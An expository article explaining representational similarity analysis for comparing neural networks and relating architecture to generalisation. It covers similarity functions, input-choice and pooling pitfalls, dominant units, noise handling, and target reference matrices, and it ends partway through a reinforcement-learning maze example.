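# Representational similarity analysis for relating a neural network's architecture to its generalisation behaviour

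## Why compare networks through similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for describing what happens inside a neural network and for comparing one network with another. A researcher gives the network a set of inputs, records how one part of it responds to each, and makes a table of how similar the responses are for every pair of inputs. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with computational models. Machine-learning researchers also use it on artificial networks, and some use it to study why certain networks generalise better than others, meaning that they perform better on inputs that were not in their training data.

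Training results alone cannot show how a network will generalise, because networks that fit the same training data equally well may behave very differently on new data. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks during Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, trained several kinds of network to answer questions about simple scenes. All of them exceeded 94% accuracy on the training set, but only two kinds still did very well when the scenes were much more crowded. Networks of the same kind can also generalise differently. One analysis in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on familiar kinds of input stayed the same, while accuracy on unfamiliar kinds shifted by at least 10% in a plurality of cases and by more than 90% in the most extreme one. Such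 networks must differ in some way that the training score does not measure, and the obvious place to look is in how they process their inputs.

### Units, layers and architectures

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, the unit's activation. Units that do this side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If a layer of three units responds to a photograph of a cat with the activations 0.9, 0 and 0.4, its activation vector for that photograph is (0.9, 0, 0.4). A layer's activation vectors for a set of inputs make up its representation of that set.

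An activation vector can be pictured as a point. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe a brain region as a space in which each neuron is a dimension, its activity is the coordinate along that dimension, and each object the animal sees corresponds to a point. A layer of an artificial network can be described the same way, with units in place of neurons.

A network's architecture consists of the number and width of its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. Its designers choose the architecture before training, which then adjusts only the weights. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position of an image, whereas a transformer uses attention, which lets each part of the input draw on other parts to a degree that the network computes for each input.

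### Kinds of generalisation

The task used by Ito and colleagues gives small examples of the different kinds of generalisation. The network receives a grid of coloured letters and an instruction such as "Exist red d". The right answer is "true" if the grid contains a red d and "false" otherwise. All other letters are distractors, and the training grids had one to five of them.

In-distribution generalisation is performance on new inputs of the same sort as the training inputs, here a new grid with no more distractors than the training grids. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs, here a grid with 10, 20, 30 or 40 distractors. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, so a grid with 20 distractors is OOD for a network trained with at most five but would not be for one trained with 20.

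Systematic generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the training set contains "Exist blue a" and "Get Location red b" but never pairs "Exist" with a red b. A network that still answers "Exist red b" correctly has recombined what it learned. Productive generalisation is success on structures larger or deeper than any in training. Instructions in this task can branch ("if a red d exists, do this, otherwise do that"), and the branches form a tree. Training a network on trees of depth one and three and then testing it on trees of depth five or seven measures productive generalisation. Ito and colleagues suggest that productive generalisation may be harder than systematic generalisation because the network must assemble a new structure instead of putting different items into a familiar one.

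A representational feature that helps a network ignore distractors may not help it follow longer instructions.

### The correspondence problem

Comparing two networks unit by unit doesn't work, because a unit's number is only its position in a list. If the networks start from different random weights, what unit 7 comes to respond to in the first may be represented in the second by unit 31, by several units together, or by none.

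The units of a hidden layer can be listed in any order without changing the function the network computes. Take a hidden layer h = σ(W₁x + b₁) followed by an output y = W₂h + b₂, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units, and suppose we replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹. The hidden layer then outputs Ph instead of h, because σ acts on each unit separately. The next layer undoes the reordering, since W₂P⁻¹Ph = W₂h, so every input still produces the same output. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, uses this reordering as a basic example of a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged.

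A network whose hidden layers have n₁, n₂, … units admits at least n₁! × n₂! × … such relabellings (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). A single hidden layer of 10 units has 3,628,800, and for a layer of 512 units the number has 1,167 digits. All of these networks compute the same function, but a unit-by-unit comparison would show nearly all of them as different.

Networks with different architectures are also hard to compare because their layers often have different widths. If one layer produces activation vectors of 100 numbers and another produces vectors of 512, subtracting or correlating them makes no sense. Some researchers fit a mapping that predicts one system's activations from the other's. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit, discussing comparisons between brains and models, point out that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally require a separate set of data.

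### Comparing relations between inputs

RSA avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs instead of units. Suppose a layer with two units responds to a cat with (0, 0), to a dog with (3, 0) and to a lorry with (0, 4). A layer with three units in another network responds to the same pictures with (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1). The layers have different numbers of units, but they arrange the pictures in the same shape, because in both layers the cat is 3 away from the dog and 4 from the lorry, and the dog is 5 from the lorry.

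A similarity matrix records such relations in a table with one row and one column for every input. Its size depends on the number of inputs, not on the width of the layer, so tables from a layer of 100 units and a layer of 512 units can be compared entry by entry. The order of the units does not affect the table either, because the distance between two activation vectors is a sum of contributions from all units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who speak of a "representational dissimilarity trick", say the table shows which distinctions between inputs the system preserves and which it disregards.

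Both networks must receive the same inputs, or at least inputs that the researcher can pair one to one, because matching rows of the two similarity matrices have to stand for the same things. Each matrix also records only that the cat lies near the dog, not what makes them similar, which might be fur, size, or the grass in the background of both photographs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, regard this loss of information as a drawback of the method's flexibility, because two systems that respond to entirely different features of the inputs can still have highly correlated similarity matrices.

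### From a philosophical dispute to machine learning

An early use of this idea on artificial networks came out of an argument about meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a mental state lies in its position in a space of neural activations, so that states close together have similar meanings. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within one space. Two people, or two networks, differ in their number of neurons and their connections, and nobody had said when their activation spaces count as the same.

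Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that comparing the distances between points is enough, so the dimensions do not need to match. To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks the same samples in different numerical codes, as if the networks were species with different eyes. For each network, they computed the distance between the hidden-layer activation vectors of every pair of samples, then correlated these distances between networks. Later work usually cites the fuller version of the paper, which they published in 2000.

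Networks that received the same code but started from different random weights had similar representational distances, with correlations above 0.87. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the distances had an average correlation of about 0.93 between networks. These distances correlated only weakly with distances between the inputs themselves (0.23 for the more natural of the two codes), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

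Laakso and Cottrell's evidence across codes is more mixed than their optimistic tone suggests. Three of the four codes gave correlations above 0.8 between hidden layers, but distances between the inputs already correlated at about 0.6 or more among those three. The fourth code, which numbered the samples in sequence, was the real test, and agreement was lower there. It fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment, a drop they attribute to shorter training. They were also looking for similarities among networks that all learned the same categories, and they explicitly set generalisation aside in the first experiment.

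Churchland had by then adopted the colour networks as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, accused him of confusing two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hard or heavy, so a method for matching brain states across different numbers of neurons is not yet a method for matching meanings. This objection is mostly not a problem for comparing two image classifiers, since the comparison need not involve any claim about meaning. In another of their arguments, a certain pattern of activity in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If that group is embedded in a larger brain with its internal connections intact, the same pattern may cause something else or nothing at all, because its effect depends on what the group connects to. This argument is harder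 to set aside because it also applies to artificial networks, where the arrangement of points in a layer does not determine what later layers do with it.

Neuroscientists faced the correspondence problem on a larger scale because they wanted to relate single-cell recordings, brain scans and computer models, which have no units in common. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, named the method and gave it its general form, drawing on earlier psychology research on similarity judgements. They computed a table of dissimilarities for each brain region and each model, then compared the tables. They demonstrated the method by comparing scans of two visual areas, taken while people looked at pictures of objects, with models of widely varying complexity.

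Machine learning researchers took up both the colour-network work and the neuroscience. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) cites both and describes the same central idea of measuring how similar the examples are to one another within each network, then comparing the resulting structures. Its score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), matched layers between networks with different starting weights and widths where earlier scores failed. In 2026, the neuroscientist Alex Williams called CKA the de facto standard in machine learning in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, but noted that a recent review had counted well over 30 competing methods. RSA in its original form is also still used. For example, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) applies it to networks that learn from rewards,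 to see which learning algorithms build a task's symmetries into the networks' representations.

### Two links between architecture and generalisation

Williams argues that similarity scores matter only so far as they lead to mechanisms, and compares them to a finding about kidneys. In the 1960s biologists found that species with a thicker inner kidney produce more concentrated urine. This correlation became valuable because it helped confirm a mechanism that explains how kidneys concentrate urine.

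Researchers studying generalisation hope to show that the architecture shapes the representation, and that the representation shapes how the network generalises. Ito and colleagues introduce their use of RSA in nearly these words. A similarity matrix describes the representation, which is the middle step, so separate evidence is needed that the architecture affects it and that it affects generalisation.

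There is broad support for the first link. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared a range of image models and found that architecture family was the main predictor of how similar their representations were. Transformers resembled one another, convolutional networks resembled one another somewhat less closely, and similarity between the two families was consistently lower. The pattern held on out-of-distribution images. Since the transformers had quite different training objectives, the objective alone is unlikely to explain the clusters. Similar architectures transform inputs in similar ways even with random weights, so a comparison of trained models doesn't show how much of the resemblance training produced and how much was there from the start.

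The second link is harder to establish. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give a reason to expect it. When a layer places certain items close together, whatever reads from that layer can easily treat them as a group and ignore their differences, and treating new cases like old ones is a large part of generalising. Consistent with this, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that generalisation in three families of image network correlated with the local dimensionality of the representation (roughly, the number of directions in which neighbouring activation vectors vary) and with how closely the models' representations agreed with one another. But such a correlation could arise if a third factor, such as better training, improved both the representation and the performance.

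A layer can also carry information that the network does not use. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish a response that carries information about a feature from one that the rest of the system uses. In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple. Activity may spill over from the brain area that registers ripeness into a neighbouring area, and a researcher could then read the apple's ripeness from the neighbouring area even though it contributes nothing to the decision. The separation can be even sharper in artificial networks. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that reordering units does not change the similarity matrix, but that other changes to the weights can reshape it drastically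 without changing any of the network's outputs.

Even good evidence that architecture shapes representation, and that representation shapes generalisation, does not show that architecture affects generalisation through representation unless both findings concern the same property of the representation. Suppose that one architecture preserves the positions of objects more faithfully than another, but that success on crowded scenes depends on preserving their colours. The similarity matrices would reflect the difference in position, but that difference would not explain why one network copes with crowded scenes and the other does not.

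## Building a similarity matrix from activations

To build a similarity matrix, a researcher chooses n inputs and a layer, then reduces the layer's response to each input to one activation vector. The researcher also chooses a function that turns two vectors into a number, and enters that number for every pair of inputs in an n by n table. Ito and colleagues, for example, drew 800 random questions about scenes with 40 to 50 distractors. They recorded the penultimate layer (the last one before the output) and computed the cosine similarity, defined below, of every two activation vectors, which gave an 800 by 800 table for each network. The table holds 319,600 distinct comparisons, because it is symmetric and its diagonal only compares inputs with themselves.

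### Choosing the inputs

Ito and colleagues sampled crowded scenes because their networks performed differently on them. All the networks answered well on the training scenes, so a difference between their matrices there would have had no obvious bearing on generalisation. Held-out inputs of the same kind as the training data help a researcher find out what a network has learned beyond any examples it may have memorised.

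The sample of inputs also limits what a similarity matrix can reveal. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain registers ripeness that uses only apples whose redness goes with ripeness, so a response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. With such a sample, a network layer that sorts by colour and one that sorts by ripeness would also produce the same blocks of high similarity in their matrices. Adding ripe green apples would distinguish the two layers. Symmetries among the inputs can also confound the analysis (*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, 2026).

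The similarity between two networks' representations depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a claim that two architectures represent images alike should be limited to the images tested. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the similarities between models varied with the dataset, especially for pairs with middling average similarity. The training objective strongly influenced whether relative similarities carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and model size did not appear to be major factors.

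Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters in a case with a known answer. Phoneticians describe vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, so distances between vowels can be computed from recordings without using the networks under study. Trained speech models reproduced these distances better than simple measurements of the sound spectrum did, by 0.0545 on a correlation scale. But for English, two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The advantage depended on which vowels were included, and increasing their number from five to as many as 28 did not measurably shift its average.

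The ranking of models was more stable. Rankings of the study's 27 representations based on two random sets of 14 vowels had a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation fell to 0.31 with only five vowels and the untrained networks left out.

Many analyses also average all inputs of one category into a single row, so the choice of categories affects the scores too. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by about 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. The gap between a strong trained model and its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. These figures come from vowels, mostly English ones, and may not hold elsewhere, but coarse categories could plausibly hide differences between networks in other domains too.

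### Choosing a layer and reducing each response to one vector

Similarity matrices are often built from the penultimate layer because the network's answer depends directly on it. For the same reason, if one network generalises correctly and another does not, their penultimate layers will probably differ, and the matrices may reflect the failure without showing where it began. Matrices from earlier layers can help to locate where the networks first differ.

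"The same layer" also has no fixed meaning across architectures. Ciernik and colleagues typically used the penultimate layer of models trained on labels, but the average-pooling layer of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at 11 places within a single transformer layer, including attention's inputs, intermediate products and output.

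Some researchers try every layer and report the best one, which favours deep networks because they have more chances of a high score. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this selection accounted for 46% of the reported advantage of many-layered models over single-layer baselines. One control is to compare networks at the same relative depth, such as halfway through.

A simple feedforward layer produces one vector per input, but a transformer layer produces one per token. A token can be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or, in the task of Ito and colleagues, a position in the grid. Researchers usually average these vectors (mean pooling) or keep just one, often the last.

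Averaging can make inputs look alike merely because they are long. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, start from the observation that token vectors in most transformers share a large common component. They model each token vector as a fixed vector μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d units. Averaging over more tokens shrinks the noise and leaves μ intact, so the averages of long inputs all lie close to μ and hence to one another. For inputs of m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

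1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

With the settings of their simulation (‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1, d = 4,096), this gives 0.71 for two inputs of 100 tokens each, but 0.55 if one has only 30 tokens, even though the inputs differ only in length. The effect also appeared in four real code models. Across 164 programming problems, the ratio of lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in how close other programming languages seemed to Python.

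Mean pooling is a particular hazard in studies of productive generalisation, where the test instructions are longer than the training instructions by design. A similarity matrix that includes both could show the long instructions as a tight cluster even if the network doesn't process them differently. In Mitra and Kumar's model, subtracting μ before computing cosines would remove this effect.

Averaging over tokens is sometimes safer than keeping one. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Mitra and Kumar found that caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when they used the final token, and less than 1% when they averaged the tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which leaves its vectors with a smaller common component. A third option is to give every token its own row, as *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language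 models* does. The table then compares tokens instead of whole inputs, and both networks must divide the text in the same way.

### Similarity functions

Let x and y be two activation vectors with entries xᵢ and yᵢ, and let ‖x‖ = √(x·x) be the length of x. Four functions are commonly used to compare them.

| Function | Formula | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | x·y = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ | Rotating all vectors together |
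| Cosine similarity | x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | The same rotation; lengthening or shortening either vector |
| Pearson correlation | The cosine after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries | Lengthening or shortening either vector; adding a constant to all its entries |
| Euclidean distance | √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²) | Rotating all vectors together; adding the same vector to all of them |

The vector (2, 4, 6) points the same way as x = (1, 2, 3) and is twice as long. Its cosine similarity and Pearson correlation with x are both 1, but its Euclidean distance from x is 3.74. The vector (3, 4, 5) is x with 2 added to every entry. Its Pearson correlation with x is also 1, but its cosine similarity is 0.98 and its Euclidean distance is 3.46.

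Cosine similarity ignores the length of activation vectors. This suits a layer in which a brighter picture merely scales up the whole response, but it would hide a feature that the network encodes in the strength of the response. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compute a three by three cosine matrix for three images, find the most similar pair and treat the remaining image as the odd one out. They prefer cosine similarity to the dot product because earlier work had found that it nearly always matched people's choices at least as well.

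Pearson correlation discards more, which can produce odd results when responses are weak. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) consider two inputs that evoke only noise. Their response vectors are both close to zero and indistinguishable, but the correlation between them is about 0, so the usual measure, one minus the correlation, gives a large dissimilarity of about 1. The choice of distance can also affect conclusions about competing hypotheses. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared RSA with two other methods for deciding which features drive a set of responses, and the differences between the methods depended partly on the distance used.

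### A three-input example

Suppose two networks, each with a layer of two units, receive the inputs a, b and c. Network 1 maps them to (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network 2 maps them to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

| Network 1 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

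| Network 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Network 1 groups b with a, and Network 2 groups b with c. In the order ab, ac, bc, the entries above the diagonal are (1, 0, 0) for Network 1 and (0, 0, 1) for Network 2. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot-product matrices are the same as the cosine matrices. Which grouping is better depends on which inputs need the same answer, and a matrix built from the correct answers can show this.

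### What a similarity matrix discards

A matrix of dot products determines the activation vectors up to an orthogonal transformation, which is multiplication by a square matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. Such a transformation rotates or reflects the whole space, and reordering the units is a special case. Write the n activation vectors as the rows of a matrix X, so that XXᵀ is the matrix of their dot products. Let Y hold another layer's vectors for the same inputs, with the same number of units (a narrower layer can be padded with units that always output zero). Then XXᵀ = YYᵀ if and only if Y = XQ for some orthogonal Q.

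If Y = XQ with Q orthogonal, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ. For any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the combinations c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ and c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ have squared lengths cᵀXXᵀc and cᵀYYᵀc, which are equal. If two combinations of the xᵢ are the same vector, their difference has length zero, so the difference between their counterparts also has length zero. Sending each combination of the xᵢ to its counterpart is therefore a well-defined linear map that preserves lengths, and hence angles. It follows that the xᵢ and the yᵢ span spaces of equal dimension, so the orthogonal complements of those spaces also have equal dimension. Sending an orthonormal basis of the first complement to one of the second extends the map to an orthogonal transformation of the whole space.

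A dot-product matrix keeps the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, and loses only the orientation of the whole arrangement relative to the units. A cosine matrix also loses the length of each vector. A matrix of Euclidean distances loses the position of the origin, because ‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y does not change when all the vectors shift by the same amount.

Pearson correlation does not change when the units are reordered, but it can change under rotation because the mean of a vector's entries depends on the axes. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of −1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns the first into (0.71, 0.71), whose entries have zero variance, so the correlation is undefined.

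In the three-input example, swapping the two units of Network 1 changes the vectors to (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) but leaves the cosine matrix the same. Rotating the original vectors by 45 degrees turns a and b into (0.71, 0.71) and c into (−0.71, 0.71). The dot product of a and c is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the matrix again stays the same.

Tripling the output of the first unit in the rotated version changes the vectors for a and b to (2.12, 0.71) and the vector for c to (−2.12, 0.71). The dot product of a and c is now −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and both vectors have a squared length of 5, so their cosine similarity drops from 0 to −0.8. But dividing the next layer's weights from that unit by three cancels the tripling and leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

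Tripling the incoming weights and bias of a linear unit triples its activation. The same holds for a rectified linear unit, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in networks made of linear layers, this kind of freedom to rescale activations can make the correlation between similarity matrices fluctuate unpredictably, even among networks that compute the same function.

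### Units and features that dominate the matrix

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per unit, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so a unit with very large activations can outweigh all the others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each unit's contribution in four language models with 768 units per layer. In one layer of XLNet, a single unit accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. Removing one unit from a late layer of BERT changed the similarities so much that the new values explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant units to zero in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2 hardly changed the models' predictions.

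Newer models vary in how large their activations get. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B rise gradually to only 30 or 40 in the final layers. Comparing the raw cosine matrices of two such models could show little more than that one of them has a unit with very large activations.

Several remedies exist, and they are not equivalent. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) sets the outsized units of Gemma models to zero before computing cosines, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five units with the highest variance. Timkey and van Schijndel had most success with standardising, which subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Afterwards, similarities between words agreed better with human judgements in almost all layers. Standardising also cancels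 any stretch of a single unit, including the one in the example above. But it makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the vectors can change the matrix. It also gives a unit that barely responds to anything as much weight as one that responds strongly.

Centring is milder because it only subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs. It helped in most of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few units still varied far more than the rest. It also makes each cosine similarity depend on the whole set of inputs, because the vectors are compared relative to their mean. The mean vector of Network 1 is (2/3, 1/3), so centring turns a and b into (1/3, −1/3) and c into (−2/3, 2/3). The cosine similarity of a and c falls from 0 to −1 because they lie on opposite sides of the mean. Adding a fourth input would generally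 change this value. Centring does not change Euclidean distances.

Rescaling individual units cannot fully correct an imbalance between features that runs through the whole layer. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only about 5%, and most units responded to the easy feature. The network's similarity matrix closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone and was very unlike those of networks trained on the hard one. A similarity matrix may therefore barely reflect a feature that is hard to compute, even if good generalisation depends on it.

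### Noise and current recommendations

Most trained networks are deterministic when in use, so one recording per input is enough. Some are not, for example because they add random noise to their activations or switch units off at random. Noise inflates the distances between activation vectors. If each of d units has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared distance grows by 2dσ², as a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) implies. In a layer of 100 units with a noise variance of 0.25, two inputs with identical noise-free responses would have an expected squared distance of 50.

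Adding a constant like this preserves the order of the distances on average, but van den Bosch and colleagues point out that the order can change if some inputs evoke noisier responses than others, or if the noise is correlated between inputs. They solve this by recording each input at least twice and multiplying the difference between x and y in one recording by the difference in another, which gives (x₁ − y₁)·(x₂ − y₂), where the subscripts number the recordings. Noise that is independent between recordings cancels on average, leaving the true squared distance. Individual estimates can be negative, but replacing these with zeros would bring the bias back, so van den Bosch and colleagues advise against it.

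Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, handle noise by setting all distances below a lower threshold to 0 and all above an upper threshold to 1, with a graded scale in between. They argue that small differences are often noise, and that differences between very large distances may be specific to one brain or one trained network. In their tests, this method identified corresponding layers and brain regions as well as standard RSA did.

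Van den Bosch and colleagues describe rsatoolbox, software meant mainly for brain data, and their advice on choosing a distance depends on the noise. For repeated recordings, the software offers the cross-validated estimate above, combined with a rescaling that gives less weight to noisy channels. Without repeats, they accept ordinary distances if the noise is independent and equally strong for all inputs. Otherwise, they recommend changing the experiment, because even the order of the distances would be unreliable. They no longer favour the correlation distance that early RSA studies used. A deterministic network has no noise to correct, and for this case they call plain Euclidean distance "an entirely valid choice".

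## Reference matrices from inputs and target codes

Researchers compare a layer's similarity matrix with a reference matrix to find out why the layer places certain inputs close together and whether the task calls for it. The reference matrix covers the same inputs but is computed outside the network, from the raw inputs, the correct answers or a theory about the task. Researchers can then study what the layer keeps by measuring how closely its matrix resembles the one it would have if it kept only pixels, or only answers.

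### Input matrices and target matrices

An input matrix compares the inputs as the network receives them. For photographs, its entries could be the cosine similarities between lists of pixel values. A layer whose matrix closely resembles the input matrix has largely preserved the arrangement of the raw inputs, including detail that the task may not need. Laakso and Cottrell made this comparison to check that their colour networks had not simply copied their inputs.

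To build a target matrix, the researcher assigns each correct answer a vector, called a target code, and computes the similarity between the codes for every pair of inputs. A layer whose matrix resembles the target matrix has organised its inputs by answer.

In the three-input example, suppose a is a photograph of a cat by day, b is a photograph of a cat at night, and c is a photograph of a dog at night. If the task is to name the animal, a and b share the target code (1, 0), and c has the code (0, 1).

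| Target matrix | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is the same as Network 1's. Network 2 grouped b with c, and the entries above the diagonal of its matrix, (0, 0, 1), have a correlation of −0.5 with the target entries, (1, 0, 0). If the two dark photographs have similar pixels and the bright one differs from both, the input matrix will look like Network 2's. Network 2 would do badly at naming animals but well at telling day from night, so a target matrix is a standard for only one task.

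A layer can match the input matrix poorly and still retain detail from the input. For example, a few units could encode an object's position precisely without reproducing the distances between the images' pixel values. The input and target matrices may also resemble each other if brightness correlates with the answer, as redness did with ripeness in the apple example.

### One-hot and graded codes

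The most common target code is one-hot, which has one entry per possible answer, set to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The dot product of two one-hot codes is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. If the inputs are sorted by answer, the target matrix has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ones can be rare when there are many possible answers. The task of Ito and colleagues has 138, so if all were equally common, fewer than 1% of pairs would share an answer.

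One-hot codes make all classes equally dissimilar, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a lorry. If a layer places cats nearer to dogs than to lorries, this structure lowers its correlation with the target matrix, even though it might help the network with an unfamiliar animal. Graded codes can represent some classes as more similar than others.

| Code | Example | Resulting comparison |
|---|---|---|
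| One-hot | cat (1, 0, 0), dog (0, 1, 0), lorry (0, 0, 1) | Cosine 0 for every pair |
| Hierarchy, with entries for animal, vehicle, cat, dog, lorry | cat (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), dog (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), lorry (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | Cosine 0.5 for cat and dog, 0 for cat and lorry |
| Coordinates | Grid cells (1, 1), (1, 2) and (9, 9) | The first cell is 1 from the second and 11.3 from the third |
| Feature list, with entries for red, blue, d, b, a | red d (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), red b (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), blue a (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | Cosine 0.5 for red d and red b, 0 for red d and blue a |

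The similarity function has to suit the code. Coordinates should be compared by distance, because cosine similarity would treat the distant cells (1, 1) and (9, 9) as identical.

A graded code also builds in an assumption about the task. The hierarchy above weights "animal" and "cat" equally, and a different weighting would produce a different matrix. Feature lists are useful for studying systematic generalisation because they specify how an unseen combination of features should relate to familiar ones. A layer that represents colour and letter separately should place a red b halfway between other red letters and other b's, even if no red b appeared in training.

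The target code used in training can shape a network's last hidden layer. When a classifier keeps training after it classifies every training example correctly, each class's activation vectors in this layer tend to cluster tightly around their mean, which is known as neural collapse. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analysed a simplified model in which training can place these vectors anywhere. With one-hot codes and classes of equal size, the class means either form a regular simplex, pointing as far away from one another as possible, or lie at right angles, as the codes do. The outcome depends on how strongly training penalises the output layer's biases. For ten classes, the cosine between two class means is −0.11 in the simplex and 0 at right angles. In both cases the cosine is the same for every pair of classes, so the layer's matrix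 correlates perfectly with the one-hot target matrix. A layer may therefore show all classes as equally dissimilar because of the training code rather than because the task lacks finer structure.

### Matrices for a hypothesised structure

A reference matrix can also express a theory about how a task is organised. The researcher enters a 1 for each pair of inputs that are equivalent under the theory and a 0 for every other pair. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, published in June 2026, applies this approach to networks that learned to navigate a simulated maze. The maze copies one that neuroscientists built for mice and has six successive two-way choices before the goal. The network receives an overhead view of the maze, controls an agent that moves through it and gets a reward of 1 at the goal.

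The study compares two theories of equivalence. One is task symmetry: two positions are equivalent if relabelling the positions and actions turns one into the other without changing the rules. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from position s to s′, and let r(s, a) be the reward. A relabelling g is a symmetry if

P(s, a, s′) = P(gs, ga, gs′) and r(s, a) = r(gs, ga)

for all positions and actions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, reflection in the diagonal through the goal swaps the top-left and bottom-right cells, and also swaps "up" with "right". Those two cells are therefore equivalent. The other theory counts positions as equivalent if they have the same best action. By that standard the two cells differ, because the agent should go right from one and up from the other.

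The researchers trained two networks with the same design of two convolutional and two fully connected layers but different output layers. One used DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Both learned to solve the maze. The researchers recorded the activation vectors for every position, subtracted the mean vector and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. For each theory, they compared the average similarity of equivalent pairs with the average over all pairs. This resembles a correlation with the 0–1 matrix, because that correlation is positive exactly when the pairs marked 1 are more similar on average than the rest.

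In the DQN network, positions related by task symmetry had similar activation vectors, while positions that merely shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern.

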